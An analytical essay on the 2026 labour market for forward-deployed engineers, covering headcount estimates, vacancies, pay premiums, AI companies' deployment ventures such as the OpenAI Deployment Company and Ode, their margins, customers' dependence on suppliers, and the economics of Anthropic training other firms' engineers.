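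The definition matters more than the sampling, because it counts people who have delivered documented returns several times, while TechCrunch's wording suggests that the other 15,000 can't deliver them. Many of them have not had time. Lee says projects in Singapore take six weeks to six months, so an engineer who became an FDE in October 2025 might have finished one long project by June. Others worked for customers who never measured the result. Fewer than one in five companies in the study reported a meaningful return from AI, and an excellent engineer who spent two years at one of the rest would struggle to qualify. The estimate is best read as the number of FDEs with a long and well-documented record, which is bound to be small in a job that grew several-fold in a year.

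Christian & Timbers also projected that demand for FDEs would increase by about 2,100% by the end of 2026. Applied to 17,000 people, that would mean 374,000 FDEs. Yet the firm puts the unadvertised hiring needs of Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and others at between 8,500 and 10,000. The percentage must therefore refer to growth from a much smaller base, probably the number of job adverts. The firm is paid to find such engineers, so it benefits when employers believe they are nearly impossible to find. Its count of 17,000 is still useful, because hardly anyone else has tried to count the people rather than the adverts.

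### How long do the jobs stay open?

The 17,000 filled jobs allow a rough estimate of the vacancy rate. Kim's *Forward-Deployed Engineers* (2026), an article by a co-founder of the recruiting company Paraform, puts the time to fill an FDE job at three months. At 810 new postings a month, about 2,400 jobs would be open in the United States at any time, or about one in eight of all FDE jobs, filled and open. The usual proportion for the US economy is around one in 20 or 25. If Indeed's 5,330 postings were all American and all genuine, the FDE figure would be nearly one in four. Any job that is expanding this fast will have many vacancies, but one in eight is high enough to suggest that employers are having trouble filling them.

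Direct evidence on how long hiring takes comes mostly from recruiters. *The AI-Native Builder Report 2026*, a June report on pay and hiring by the search firm Christian & Timbers, found that searches for senior "AI-native" engineers, who design products around AI from the start, take at least 54 days longer than searches for comparable senior engineers. Employers who struggle to hire are more likely to pay a search firm, so Christian & Timbers' clients probably have vacancies that are harder to fill than most.

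The age of adverts on a job site is an even less reliable guide. Valletta Software's *Forward Deployed Engineer Jobs* points out that job feeds contain only open postings, so they leave out every job that has been filled. If companies post ten easy jobs a week, which take two weeks to fill, and one hard job a week, which takes a year, then 20 easy adverts and 52 hard ones are open on any given day. A researcher who looked at the site would conclude that most FDE jobs are hard to fill, when only one in 11 is. Some employers also leave an advert up permanently to collect applications.

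Recruiters often compare growth in demand with growth in supply, which can mislead in a similar way. Kim writes that FDE postings grew 800% between January and September 2025 while the pool of candidates grew about 50%, so the number of candidates per posting fell to a sixth of its earlier level. But Kim doesn't give the starting number. If there were 12 candidates per job in January, there were still two in September, but if there were three, there was only one for every two jobs. Christian & Timbers reports, from Lightcast data, that demand for AI-native engineers is 3.4 times the supply. But its chart sets both at 100 in early 2023, so 3.4 seems to be the ratio of their growth since then. If there were four qualified people for every job in 2023, there would still be slightly more than one now.

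Employers' behaviour under pressure is more persuasive. Orosz heard in May 2026 that Google Cloud had cut its hiring process for FDEs, previously four to six interviews over several weeks, to as few as two interviews in two days, and he wondered whether the company was desperate. Each interview a company drops raises the chance of a bad hire, and a company with many good applicants has little reason to rush. Google seems to have decided that losing candidates to faster rivals was the greater risk. In Christian & Timbers' searches for senior AI-native engineers, employers that finished within four weeks secured the candidate about three times as often as slower ones. Quick hiring also shortens vacancies, so there can be a shortage even when few job adverts are old.

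### What the jobs pay

Lightcast's median advertised salary for FDEs was over $188,000, against roughly $145,000 for ordinary software engineers, a premium of about $43,000, or 30%. In Singapore, Randstad's country director told Lee that a mid-career FDE earns at least 120,000 Singapore dollars a year and a traditional software engineer at least 90,000, a premium of a third. The two premiums are similar even though the labour markets are very different.

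Pay varies far more among individual employers. Deloitte's advert for a *Forward Deployed Engineer – AWS*, a job working on Amazon's cloud, gives a pay range that starts well below the median for ordinary software engineers. Rijo collected adverts from two marketing technology companies, PubMatic in New York and Adverity in London.

| Job and source | Yearly pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
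| FDE at Deloitte, from its advert | $113,100 to $208,300 | salary range, with a possible bonus on top |
| Average FDE on Indeed, from LeadDev | $171,911 | base salary |
| Median US advert in Lightcast's data, from Fore | over $188,000 | advertised salary |
| FDE at PubMatic, from Rijo | $200,000 to $300,000 | advertised pay |
| Some FDE jobs at Anthropic, from Fore | up to $400,000 | top of the advertised range |
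| FDEs from Palantir and leading AI developers, from Christian & Timbers | $620,000 | salary, bonus and shares |
| FDE at Adverity, London, from Rijo | £65,000 to £90,000 | advertised pay |
| FDE in India, from IANS | about 1.2 million rupees | average base pay |

The American figures differ partly because the $620,000 includes shares, while the Indeed and Lightcast figures are salaries. Not every FDE at an AI developer will get valuable shares. Separate companies employ FDEs for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Orosz expects that any shares those companies offer will not be in OpenAI or Anthropic.

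A 30% premium is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks, because part of it compensates engineers for heavy travel. An OpenAI job description asks for up to 50% travel, and Kraus, who often worked in remote places for Palantir, told LeadDev that people burn out sooner in jobs with constant travel than in other jobs. Part of the premium may also come from geography. Suppose ordinary software engineers earn $180,000 in San Francisco and New York and about $136,000 elsewhere, and that a fifth of ordinary jobs but half of FDE jobs are in those two cities. Then about $13,000 of the $43,000 gap would exist even if FDEs earned the same as ordinary engineers in the same city. FDEs may also be more senior on average than the engineers in the comparison.

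The premium would be evidence of a shortage only if it were growing. If FDEs already earned 30% more in 2023, the figure would show only that the job is demanding. Christian & Timbers reports that pay for AI-native engineers rose faster over 18 months than pay in any other engineering role. This is the right kind of evidence, but it concerns a related job and comes from the firm's own searches. Search firms usually charge a percentage of the salary, so they earn more when pay rises. No public data yet track the pay of FDEs and comparable engineers over several years.

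The spread of pay is more informative than the average. In Singapore, Databricks advertised an FDE job at 20,700 Singapore dollars a month or more, while the telephone company Singtel advertised one from 5,000. Singtel's minimum comes to 60,000 a year, a third less than Randstad's starting figure for an ordinary software engineer. The gap is too wide for these to be the same job. Many companies can apparently fill jobs called FDE at fairly normal wages, while a few compete fiercely for people who have already put AI into production at large organisations. Christian & Timbers warns clients that an offer below $500,000 in total won't win an FDE from Palantir or a leading AI developer. The case for a real shortage is good for people with that kind of record, but much weaker for others with the title.

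### Does bidding create engineers or only move them?

An insurer might hire an experienced FDE from a bank for a large raise. The bank then replaces her with someone from a start-up, the start-up recruits from Palantir, and Palantir hires a graduate. Three engineers are now better paid and four jobs have been advertised, but the graduate is the only new FDE. If Palantir had left its job empty, the number of FDEs would not have grown at all. Chains like this also inflate counts of job postings, because one new job can lead to several adverts.

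Much of the competition seems to be for people who already have jobs. In about 70% of the senior AI-native searches in Christian & Timbers' report, the employer hired someone who had not been looking for a job. Adam Moore, who founded the recruitment firm Morela, told LeadDev that the market is small because there are only so many current and former Palantir FDEs. One of the two FDEs Lee interviewed in Singapore had moved from Palantir to OpenAI. In an article in The Logic, a product director at the Canadian legal software company Clio compared the right candidate to a "unicorn". Some companies even buy whole firms to get their engineers.

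An engineer who builds demonstrations that nobody uses may do far more good at a hospital that is ready to deploy AI, and employers usually recruit her by offering a higher salary. But she leaves behind an unfinished project and colleagues who relied on her knowledge of the old systems. And if all the employers competing for engineers raise their offers by 20% in the same month, few engineers change jobs and every employer's costs go up.

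High pay increases the supply of forward-deployed engineers (FDEs) when it attracts people who don't already do the job. Moore has seen data engineers with strong analytical backgrounds move into the role successfully. Giancarlo Hirsch of the recruitment firm Glocomms told LeadDev that sales engineers who know a single industry well, such as finance, are now extremely valuable. Orosz expects openings for new graduates, who are getting fewer jobs at product companies and might not get into Google any other way. There are many potential recruits, since the United States has well over a million software developers and 10,000 more FDEs would be less than 1% of them.

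These engineers need experience, which money can't buy quickly. JC Christian, co-founder of Christian & Timbers, told Washington Technology (*A subset of the tech talent supply crunch to watch out for*, 2026) that the elite group will grow if junior FDEs work under its members on large problems. If each of the 2,000 took on three juniors, and half of the juniors had a solid record after two years, there would be 5,000 proven engineers. But employers would have to let their scarcest people spend time teaching when they could be earning fees from customers. A rival may also hire the junior away as soon as she is useful, so each company is tempted to hire engineers that others have trained, even though this doesn't help companies as a group.

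The Academy aims to increase the supply directly. Its target of 10,000 engineers worldwide equals nearly 60% of the number of forward-deployed engineers (FDEs) that Christian & Timbers found in the United States. The residents are already senior engineers, though, so each employer gains an FDE but loses some of the work that person did before.

### Fewer office jobs, more of these

While companies compete for FDEs, American office workers in general face a poor job market. In November 2026, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research organisation, and RAISE US had found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted. They attribute most of the gap to companies not hiring, and name AI as a possible cause. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) reported that finance, insurance, information and business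 services had been losing jobs since late 2022 while their output grew. It gave several reasons, including automation and companies correcting for excessive hiring during the pandemic.

The difference in size explains most of the puzzle. Indeed had 5,330 FDE adverts, about one for every 280 of the missing jobs, so the number of FDEs could double again without noticeably changing the national figures.

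The market for software jobs is also growing in some ways and weak in others. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026) shows an index of 72 on 1 May 2026, more than a quarter below its February 2020 level of 100. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that software adverts on Indeed had risen 14% in the year to April, which means the index was at about 63 a year earlier if the two series are comparable. More than 47% of the adverts now mentioned AI. Fortune described traditional developers as having a harder time finding work, while developers fluent in AI were in demand.

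After ChatGPT appeared, companies changed the kind of people they looked for more than the number, according to LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*. The finding comes from the economists Faezeh Khosravi and Elaine Liu, who used LinkUp's data to study 77.8 million online job adverts from 186 countries between 2021 and mid-2025. The study ends before most of the growth in FDE adverts, but the pattern would explain how an employer can turn away good applicants for one job and fail to fill another.

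The same decision can cause both. If the home insurer expects an agent to handle small water-damage claims, it may hire one FDE to build the agent and not replace the next ten claims handlers who leave. That would reduce white-collar employment by nine while increasing demand for FDEs by one. A young graduate who hoped to start as a claims handler can't take the FDE job because she can't write production code, so her search for work doesn't relieve the shortage.

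Experienced programmers are better placed to switch. Chris Slovak, a field technology chief at the AI company Unframe, told LeadDev that professional services firms can use the forward-deployed engineer (FDE) title to find work for engineers left idle because AI now does some of their software development. This adds people who can program and are used to working with clients. That may be enough for a customer with a simple project, but it does little for a company that wants someone who has already taken an agent through a bank's security review.

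## How do AI and cloud companies send in their own engineers?

A company that can't recruit a proven FDE can ask a supplier to embed one of its own engineers, who then works inside the company for weeks to years. Palantir built its business this way, and in 2026 the biggest AI and cloud companies committed billions of dollars to doing the same. OpenAI and Anthropic each also set up a deployment company, a separate firm that the AI developer owns with investors and that sells the services of embedded engineers.

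### Who pays the engineers and who keeps the software

The engineers stay on the supplier's payroll, and the customer pays the supplier. If the home insurer signed such a contract, two or three of the supplier's engineers would get passes and logins, sit with the claims handlers and take their priorities from the claims director. A manager at the supplier would still decide their pay and next posting.

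Teams are small. Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's in-house FDE programme, says one to five FDEs usually join a customer and stay for months or years, according to 赵, in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report from late July. Ode, the deployment company that Anthropic formed with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, uses teams of similar size. Its technology chief, Eddie Siegel, said on a podcast in December that for a long time a team was two engineers and a part-time product manager. He added that Ode had taken over one job from a firm with more than 30 people on it. Neely (2026), in *The billable hour has a Claude Code problem*, notes that Siegel has good reason to favour that comparison. It also leaves out how much of the groundwork the larger team had already done.

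Some suppliers stay for much less time. Hyde, a start-up that competes with Ode, sends two engineers for about four weeks, according to *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), Le Fil IA's AI-written French summary of an article in The Information. That may be enough time to build an agent on modern systems that already connect to one another, but at the insurer, the engineers could spend all four weeks waiting for access to the claims database.

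Consultancies have traditionally charged for time, but if a coding agent halves the hours in a project, the firm needs twice as many projects to earn the same amount. Most of Ode's customers pay a fixed fee instead. LogicGate, which makes software for managing risk and compliance, paid roughly a few million dollars for an agent that cut the time to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or less.

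Suppliers would also like to be paid for results, but The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that AI developers and private equity firms are still working out how to charge. Fewer than 10% of Ode's customers pay a performance bonus. The two sides have to agree on what to measure, what the starting level was and what counts as success. Ode negotiates these terms after the contract is signed, once an exploratory phase has produced some data. In the insurer's case, if a mild winter leads to fewer burst pipes and claims costs fall, the two sides would have to agree on how much of the saving is due to the agent.

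A client may refuse to pay by results even when the results are easy to measure. Siegel described a client that was paying about a dollar to process each document. Ode expected to cut this to around eight cents, and offered to work for a flat fee plus a share of any savings below 20 cents. The client would have kept the first 80 cents saved on each document and shared only the last 12. According to Neely, it still refused because it believed Ode would succeed and wanted all of the savings. A client that doubted the forecast would have had more reason to accept, since it would have owed no share of savings if Ode failed. Suppliers that insist on payment by results may therefore get the less promising projects.

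Contracts also differ on who owns the software. Ode's customers own what it builds for them and can keep using or even resell it without paying royalties. LogicGate is selling its agent to other companies. But Anthropic's own engineers prefer to keep the software they write and license it to the customer, and some companies have refused those terms, according to Le Fil IA. An insurer that has spent six months explaining its claims process to a supplier, for example, won't want a rival insurer to get the resulting agent.

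The supplier learns from the work regardless of who owns the code. When OpenAI (2026) announced its deployment company, it said it would generalise the solutions that work best and take them to more organisations. Engineers who have seen an insurer's old policy system freeze halfway through a payment will remember it at the next insurer. If they see the same failure at five customers, the AI developer has a good reason to build a standard way for agents to recover from an interrupted action. Customers benefit too, because each gets the lessons from the others' failures.

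### The OpenAI Deployment Company

OpenAI announced the OpenAI Deployment Company on 11 May 2026, with more than $4 billion of initial investment. The private equity firm TPG leads a group of 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (companies that connect other firms' technology). Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield are co-leads. OpenAI owns the majority and keeps control. It plans to spend the money on expanding operations and buying other firms. At launch, it didn't disclose how it would charge or which industries it would target (WinBuzzer, 2026).

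OpenAI wanted the company to have engineers from the first day, so it agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm that had built AI systems for the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games developer Supercell. Tomoro brought about 150 people, whom OpenAI describes as FDEs and "Deployment Specialists", so the number of engineers is somewhat lower. In July the company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, and the deal expanded the company's staff to "hundreds" of FDEs, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). OpenAI didn't disclose the price, and the deal still needed regulatory clearance, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI buys Northslope to put its engineers inside your business*. OpenAI is also temporarily lending the company some of its in-house FDEs.

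These purchases gave OpenAI a workforce much faster than hiring would have, though they mostly moved existing FDEs to a new employer.

A separate company lets OpenAI bring in outside investors, who help pay for hiring and also bring customers, since OpenAI's partners in the venture sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. OpenAI's stated reason is that the work needs its own pace and operating model. One risk is that engineers in a separate firm will lose touch with the product. OpenAI says the company will operate as an extension of OpenAI and keep its customers connected to the research and product teams. In-house FDEs on loan to the company should also help at first, though they are due to return.

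By late July, more than two months after the launch, the company was still choosing its first customers and planned to give priority to those with a long relationship with OpenAI. This makes sensible use of scarce engineers, because these customers have already signed a contract and completed the security questionnaire. However, companies that have barely started with AI will wait longest, even though they may need the most help.

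### One engineer at BBVA

The best-described result of OpenAI embedding its engineers comes from BBVA, a large Spanish bank. Its risk department had spent months building an AI application to analyse credit risk, the danger that a borrower won't repay. The tool was right less than 60% of the time. OpenAI sent one engineer, who proposed a different design in which additional agents reviewed the other agents' output. Accuracy rose to 80%. Fran Martínez López, who is in charge of transforming the bank's risk work, said OpenAI had shown his team how to build this kind of system, according to 赵.

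Reviewing agents can help because finding a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. Suppose one agent reads a borrower's accounts and reports annual profit as 40 million euros. A second agent, assigned only to check that number against the source, notices that the accounts are in thousands and sends the answer back. If the original tool was right 58% of the time, the reviewers would have to correct just over half of its mistakes, without spoiling any correct answers, to bring it to 80%. The engineer may have changed other things too, so the reviewers may not account for all of the gain.

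The share of wrong answers fell from more than 40% to 20%, a drop large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation even if the bank tested the tool on only 100 cases. But one answer in five is still wrong, so an analyst has to check the output before anyone lends money on it. As with the insurer's claims, the 80% accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the errors are costly.

BBVA is an interested witness, since both it and OpenAI would like the project to look successful. The bank is a founding partner of the OpenAI Deployment Company and describes itself as a flagship client of OpenAI since the end of 2025. Under their agreement, OpenAI is extending ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, to all 120,000 of the bank's employees. However, López admitted that his own team had worked on the tool for months without succeeding, and the bank gains little by saying so.

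One case of this kind can prove that an outside engineer can make a large difference to a capable in-house team that is stuck. It can't show how often that happens, since OpenAI has many customers and no reason to publicise the projects that failed. It also can't show how much the engineer contributed, because the bank's team might have reached 70% by itself over the same period, perhaps just by switching to a newer model. To answer both questions, readers would need OpenAI to publish results for every customer it sent engineers to in a given year, ideally alongside results for similar customers that got none.

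The engineer at BBVA also came from OpenAI's in-house FDE programme. The Deployment Company had not yet picked its first customers when the bank's result appeared, so the case doesn't show how well the newly bought teams work. López mostly valued knowledge of how to build such a system, and the bank's own staff might have learned the same design from a good course.

### Ode and the companies its investors own

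Anthropic's deployment company appeared a week before OpenAI's. On 4 May, Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs announced $1.5 billion for a firm that would help businesses use Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026). Hwang, a reporter at South Korea's DigitalToday, writes that the first three put in $300 million each and Goldman Sachs $150 million. The remaining $450 million presumably comes from the other investors, which include Apollo, General Atlantic and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC. If ownership is proportional to investment, Anthropic owns about a fifth of the firm, whereas OpenAI owns most of its own deployment company.

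The new firm also began with a purchase, buying Fractional AI, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, on 21 May. Blackstone's *The AI-Native Enterprise Services Firm Backed by Anthropic* (2026) called Fractional's team the new firm's operational centrepiece. Two of Fractional's founders, Chris Taylor and Siegel, now run the firm, which took the name Ode with Anthropic in July. Fractional had been a partner of OpenAI for 11 months and was to end that partnership as part of the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026). In August Ode bought a second firm, Casper Studios, for its experience with skills and connectors for Claude, according to Millward's *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (2026).

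By late August Ode had about 160 senior engineers, according to *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter summary of another Wall Street Journal article. Hellman & Friedman (2026) say most of the team have advanced degrees and at least ten years of practical experience, and many used to be technical founders. Engineers with that background are useful in a claims department but very hard to hire in large numbers.

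Private equity firms are natural first customers for such a company. They buy businesses, try to make them more profitable and sell them some years later, usually at a multiple of yearly profit. If an agent raises a company's profit by $2 million a year and buyers pay 12 times profit, the owner can sell the company for $24 million more, which makes a fee of a few million dollars look small. The owner also has board seats, so it can make sure the chief executive gives the project attention, which an FDE who arrives through the IT department often struggles to get. Some of these owners are counting on AI to raise profits at companies that have proved hard to sell.

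An owner with dozens of companies also gives a supplier similar problems to solve at different companies. Ode's engineers at two accounting firms, Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly, are mapping how auditors work so that agents can take over some of their tasks. A second, similar project should go faster than the first, even though each customer owns its own code.

A company may buy from Ode partly because its owner has invested in Ode, so such sales are weak evidence that the service is worth the price. Ode works with several dozen companies. Its investors own roughly half of them, including at least six owned by Blackstone, according to Le Fil IA. Sales to the other half are stronger evidence, because those companies didn't have this reason to choose Ode.

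The most impressive figures come from Chamberlain Group, a maker of garage-door openers connected to the venture through its owner, Blackstone. Three-person Ode teams are helping Chamberlain build a "digital doorman" business, in which cameras recognise familiar faces and report deliveries. Chamberlain now expects this business to bring in $500 million a year by 2030, up from a projection of at most $160 million before the venture. That forecast depends on selling a lot of cameras, which takes far more than good software. LogicGate's saving of 30 days on each new customer is a more modest result but a more useful one, because LogicGate can already measure it.

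### Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Cloud companies gain from sending engineers because an agent in production uses their servers every day. They earn money from that use whichever AI developer made the model, but almost nothing from a pilot that stays on a laptop.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is building a $1 billion forward deployed organisation. Microsoft is putting $2.5 billion and 6,000 experts into its equivalent, the Frontier Company, according to a July headline in 华尔街见闻. The Chinese verb in the headline usually means reassigning people, so many of the 6,000 may have worked for Microsoft already, perhaps as solutions architects and consultants. If so, customers get people who know Microsoft's products very well, but some of them may not have put an agent into production before.

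In September, Accenture and Google Cloud joined to field 1,000 engineers who will work alongside large customers to deploy AI agents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拟斥资1亿美元培训万名工程师，破解企业AI落地“人才荒”* (2026). Accenture appears to supply the engineers, so Google gets a large field force without adding 1,000 salaries, and Accenture gets a closer relationship with a supplier whose technology it already installs. Google is also hiring its own forward-deployed engineers (FDEs).

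### Billions of dollars and a few thousand people

Announcements tend to lead with the money, which is a poor guide to how many engineers are at work.

| Programme | Money committed | People |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deployment Company | more than $4 billion | "hundreds" of FDEs, including most of Tomoro's 150 |
| Microsoft's Frontier Company | $2.5 billion | 6,000 experts |
| Ode | $1.5 billion | about 160 engineers |
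| AWS's forward deployed organisation | $1 billion | |
| Accenture with Google Cloud | | 1,000 engineers |

Ode's $1.5 billion comes to more than $9 million for each of its 160 engineers. If each costs $600,000 a year, close to the total pay that Christian & Timbers reported for FDEs at leading AI developers, the money would last more than 15 years even without revenue from customers. Most of it must be for future hiring and acquisitions, and investors in such ventures often hand over committed money only when the company asks for it. Microsoft's figures work out to about $417,000 a person, which would cover roughly a year of an experienced engineer's pay and costs and looks more like a budget for existing staff.

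The headcounts are not strictly comparable either. An "expert" at Microsoft may be an adviser who writes no production code, while Ode's 160 are engineers. The 6,000 and the 1,000 are planned programme sizes, and some of those people may not have reached a customer yet. The OpenAI Deployment Company employed hundreds of FDEs in July, before it had chosen its first customers.

### Few customers at a time

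With three engineers on each team, Ode can serve about 53 customers at once, which is consistent with the several dozen it has. If the OpenAI Deployment Company has 400 forward-deployed engineers and also sends three to each customer, it can serve about 130 at once. At six months per customer, it would need more than seven years to help all of the more than 2,000 businesses that its partners sponsor. OpenAI says more than a million businesses use its products.

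Suppliers therefore choose which clients to take. According to MarketScale, Taylor told TechCrunch that Ode looks for companies whose chief executive ranks AI as a first or second priority, and that its projects are typically the most important change a client will make in the next two years. The home insurer's water-damage agent would be unlikely to qualify. The insurer handles 600 small claims a week at 20 minutes each, so even an agent that needed no checking would save 200 hours a week, the work of five or six handlers. Few suppliers would assign two of their best engineers to that, and the insurer could not justify a fee of several million dollars.

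Growth is difficult because each new customer needs more engineers. Le Fil IA names the shortage of engineers as the main constraint on these ventures. Hyde's chief executive, Anirudh Sanga, says that demand for his company's service has roughly doubled every month for three months, which is about an eightfold increase. No firm can find eight times as many senior engineers in a quarter. AI may ease the shortage somewhat. If two engineers with a coding agent can really do what 30 people used to, each can serve far more customers. But a coding agent can't shorten the wait for access to a customer's database, which can take a month.

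### Thinner margins than software

A software company typically keeps 70 to 80 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of serving the customer, because one more copy costs very little. Consultancies often keep 30 or 40 cents, since they pay someone for every hour of work. Embedding engineers with customers is closer to consulting. No profit figures for Ode or the OpenAI Deployment Company seem to be public yet.

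Suppose a supplier charges $1.5 million for a six-month project and sends three people who each cost $600,000 a year. Together they cost $150,000 a month, or $900,000 for the project, which leaves a margin of 40%. If the customer's IT department then bars all changes for two months, the cost rises to $1.2 million and the margin falls to 20%. With a four-month delay, the supplier makes no profit. Siegel mentioned such problems on the podcast, including months of building before anyone can measure a result and customers who barely use what they get.

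The supplier can reduce the cost by reusing its work, as Palantir did. Ode gives customers the code, which makes reuse harder. Anthropic's in-house team licenses its software, so it can still reuse the work, but it has lost some customers as a result. Hyde's approach is between these two. It charges a recurring fee for its platform, while nearly half of its contracted revenue depends on results such as a car dealer meeting its sales targets.

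AI developers can accept a low margin on the engineers because they also sell the model. A company whose agent handles customer requests all day keeps paying OpenAI or Anthropic long after the engineers have left. The other investors in a deployment company don't directly share in that income. Anthropic gains if an agent at Chamberlain uses Claude heavily, while Blackstone, which owns Chamberlain, would rather see a small bill. These two owners of the deployment company will usually agree, because both want a system that works, but their interests differ when an engineer has to choose between an expensive model and a cheaper one that is nearly as good.

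### Competing with the consultancies

When OpenAI or Anthropic sends its own engineers to a client, it does work it might have left to Accenture or Deloitte, which also sell its products. Millward notes that Anthropic revealed in May that it was building its own services firm while also investing in the companies that install Claude for others. A consultancy that spends months persuading a client to adopt Claude could reasonably fear losing the project to Ode.

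OpenAI has dealt with part of the problem by selling consultancies shares in its deployment company. Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey are all investors, so they earn something when the company wins work they might have wanted. All three also have engineers in the first cohorts of Anthropic's Academy. They seem to be making sure they have a place whichever AI developer does better.

Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thinks the AI developers need consultancies more than they admit. He told the Journal that they are technically strong but lack access to boards and senior executives and can't hold a deep conversation about transforming a business. OpenAI replied that it regularly talks with boards about their AI strategy. Both can be right, since a chief executive will take a call from OpenAI, but OpenAI has much less practice in telling 5,000 employees that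 their jobs are about to change. Vikas Taneja of the consultancy BCG said that consultants are most useful for this kind of change, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

Both developers say there is room for everyone. Colleen Kapase, who oversees OpenAI's partnerships, said that turning models into business value takes an ecosystem of trusted partners. Garvan Doyle, who leads forward deployed engineering for Anthropic in the Americas, described Ode as an addition to Anthropic's "growing ecosystem of partners". Limited capacity supports that claim for now, since a firm that can serve 50 or 130 customers at a time leaves nearly all of the market to others. The conflict is sharper over the largest and most profitable projects, because the deployment companies pick those.

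### Customers' fear of dependence

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has been warning other chief executives that the leading AI developers are collecting their companies' data and know-how and will eventually compete with them, according to Parekh. Karp has a commercial interest in this warning, because he presents Palantir, with its own FDEs on site, as the protection. But an embedded engineer does see more than an ordinary supplier does. The engineer at the insurer learns how it prices risk, which claims it disputes and where its controls are weak. She keeps that knowledge even if a contract forbids her to pass on documents.

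In August OpenAI previewed a system meant to detect misuse without keeping any customer data. Anthropic instead began to require business customers of its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days. It acknowledged that the requirement would be unpopular and might cost it sales, but called it essential for catching sophisticated attacks that spread over many requests. At a company that handles medical notes, the security team must also approve this outside storage.

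Customers may also become dependent on one developer's models. OpenAI presents its engineers' closeness to its research as an advantage, because they can build for abilities that future OpenAI models will have. But a customer that accepts this ties its plans to OpenAI's future products. Ode is more flexible in principle. It can use competing AI products when a client's requirements demand it, according to MarketScale, and its customers own their software. Still, Anthropic part-owns Ode and has lent it engineers, so a rival's model would probably have to be clearly better before Ode recommended it.

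Owning the code only partly protects the insurer from depending on its supplier. The agent's instructions would be tuned to one model, and another model might follow them less well. If the insurer also keeps its eval, it can run a competitor's model on the same claims and see within a day how much performance it would lose by switching. It also needs someone on its own staff who understands the results. A customer that lets the visiting engineers do everything will have nobody who can change the agent after they leave, and will have to call the same supplier back.

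## Why would an AI company train other firms' engineers?

Anthropic offers to train the home insurer's own engineer to build and maintain the claims agent. If the whole $100 million goes to the residency and 10,000 people complete it, Anthropic will spend $10,000 on each engineer, and none of them will work for Anthropic. They can change jobs the week after they earn the badge, and they can use much of what they learned to build on OpenAI's models.

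Economists have long asked why anyone would pay to train a worker who is free to leave. Their answers suggest that the insurer should hesitate to pay, but that Anthropic has much less reason to hesitate.

### Skills that an engineer can take elsewhere

The classic account is *Investment in Human Capital*, by the economist Becker (1962). He separated general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which makes her more productive mainly at the firm that provides it. He argued that when employers compete for workers, a firm will provide general training only if it doesn't have to pay for it.

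Suppose the insurer's engineer produces $150,000 of value a year and earns the same. A course costs the insurer $30,000, including the work she misses, and afterwards she produces $170,000 a year at any company. Rival employers will offer her $170,000, so the insurer must either match that salary and get no return on its $30,000, or lose her.

Becker put this in an equation for the training period:

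MP + G = W + C

MP is what the engineer would produce if she weren't in training, W is her wage during training, and C is the full cost of the course. G is the profit, in today's money, that the employer later makes by paying her less than she produces. With fully general training G is zero, so W = MP − C. The engineer accepts $120,000 in the training year and earns the difference back in 18 months. She therefore pays for the course through her lower wage, even if the insurer is billed for it.

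With specific training, rivals still offer her only $150,000, so the insurer can profit from the training and is willing to pay for it. But the insurer loses what it spent if she quits, and she would lose anything she spent if it dismissed her, so Becker expected them to share both the cost and the gain.

His example of an employer that got this wrong was the American military. It paid for pilots' training and then paid the trained pilots less than airlines did. Recruits were easy to find, but re-enlistment was lowest among people with the skills most useful in civilian jobs. Well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. An insurer that nominates its best engineer for the residency and gives her a 3% raise afterwards would be making the same mistake.

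Yet many firms do pay for general training. Acemoglu and Pischke, in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, explained this by dropping the assumption of perfect competition for workers. Suppose the course still raises the engineer's output by $20,000, but outside offers rise by only $8,000 because changing jobs is a nuisance and other companies can't tell how good she is. The insurer can pay her $158,000, keep $12,000 a year and recover its $30,000 in two and a half years. It gains because the gap between her output and her pay widens as she learns, which economists call wage compression. An employer that underpays everyone by the same $10,000, trained or not, gains nothing by training them. Booth and Zoega, in *Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm Financed General Training?*, replied that firms can have reasons to pay for training even without wage compression,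 though they agreed that it helps.

In Acemoglu and Pischke's *Why Do Firms Train?*, the gap arises because the current employer knows a worker's ability better than other firms do, so those firms bid cautiously. Employers keep this advantage and train a lot when few workers quit, but they have little power over workers and train little when many quit. Both patterns are stable in the model.

The market for proven FDEs looks more like the second pattern, since recruiters mostly approach people who already have jobs. A trusted badge makes the problem worse for the employer because every other insurer can now see what only her own managers used to know. Outside offers rise and the gap narrows. The better the Academy's badge works, the less reason an employer has to pay for it, and the more the Academy depends on other funding.

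### The supplier's return

Becker also considered training that is useful at a group of firms "defined by product, type of work, or geographical location". Carpentry, for example, is useful throughout the construction industry. He expected trainees to pay for such training, because no single firm could easily collect the return.

Knowledge of Claude is useful at all the firms that use it, and Anthropic earns money from every one of them. If the insurer's engineer moves to a bank that also uses Claude, the insurer loses its investment in her, but Anthropic can still earn a return on its own. If the bank has never used Claude, Anthropic may gain a customer. Anthropic loses out mainly if she switches to a competitor's model or stops doing this work.

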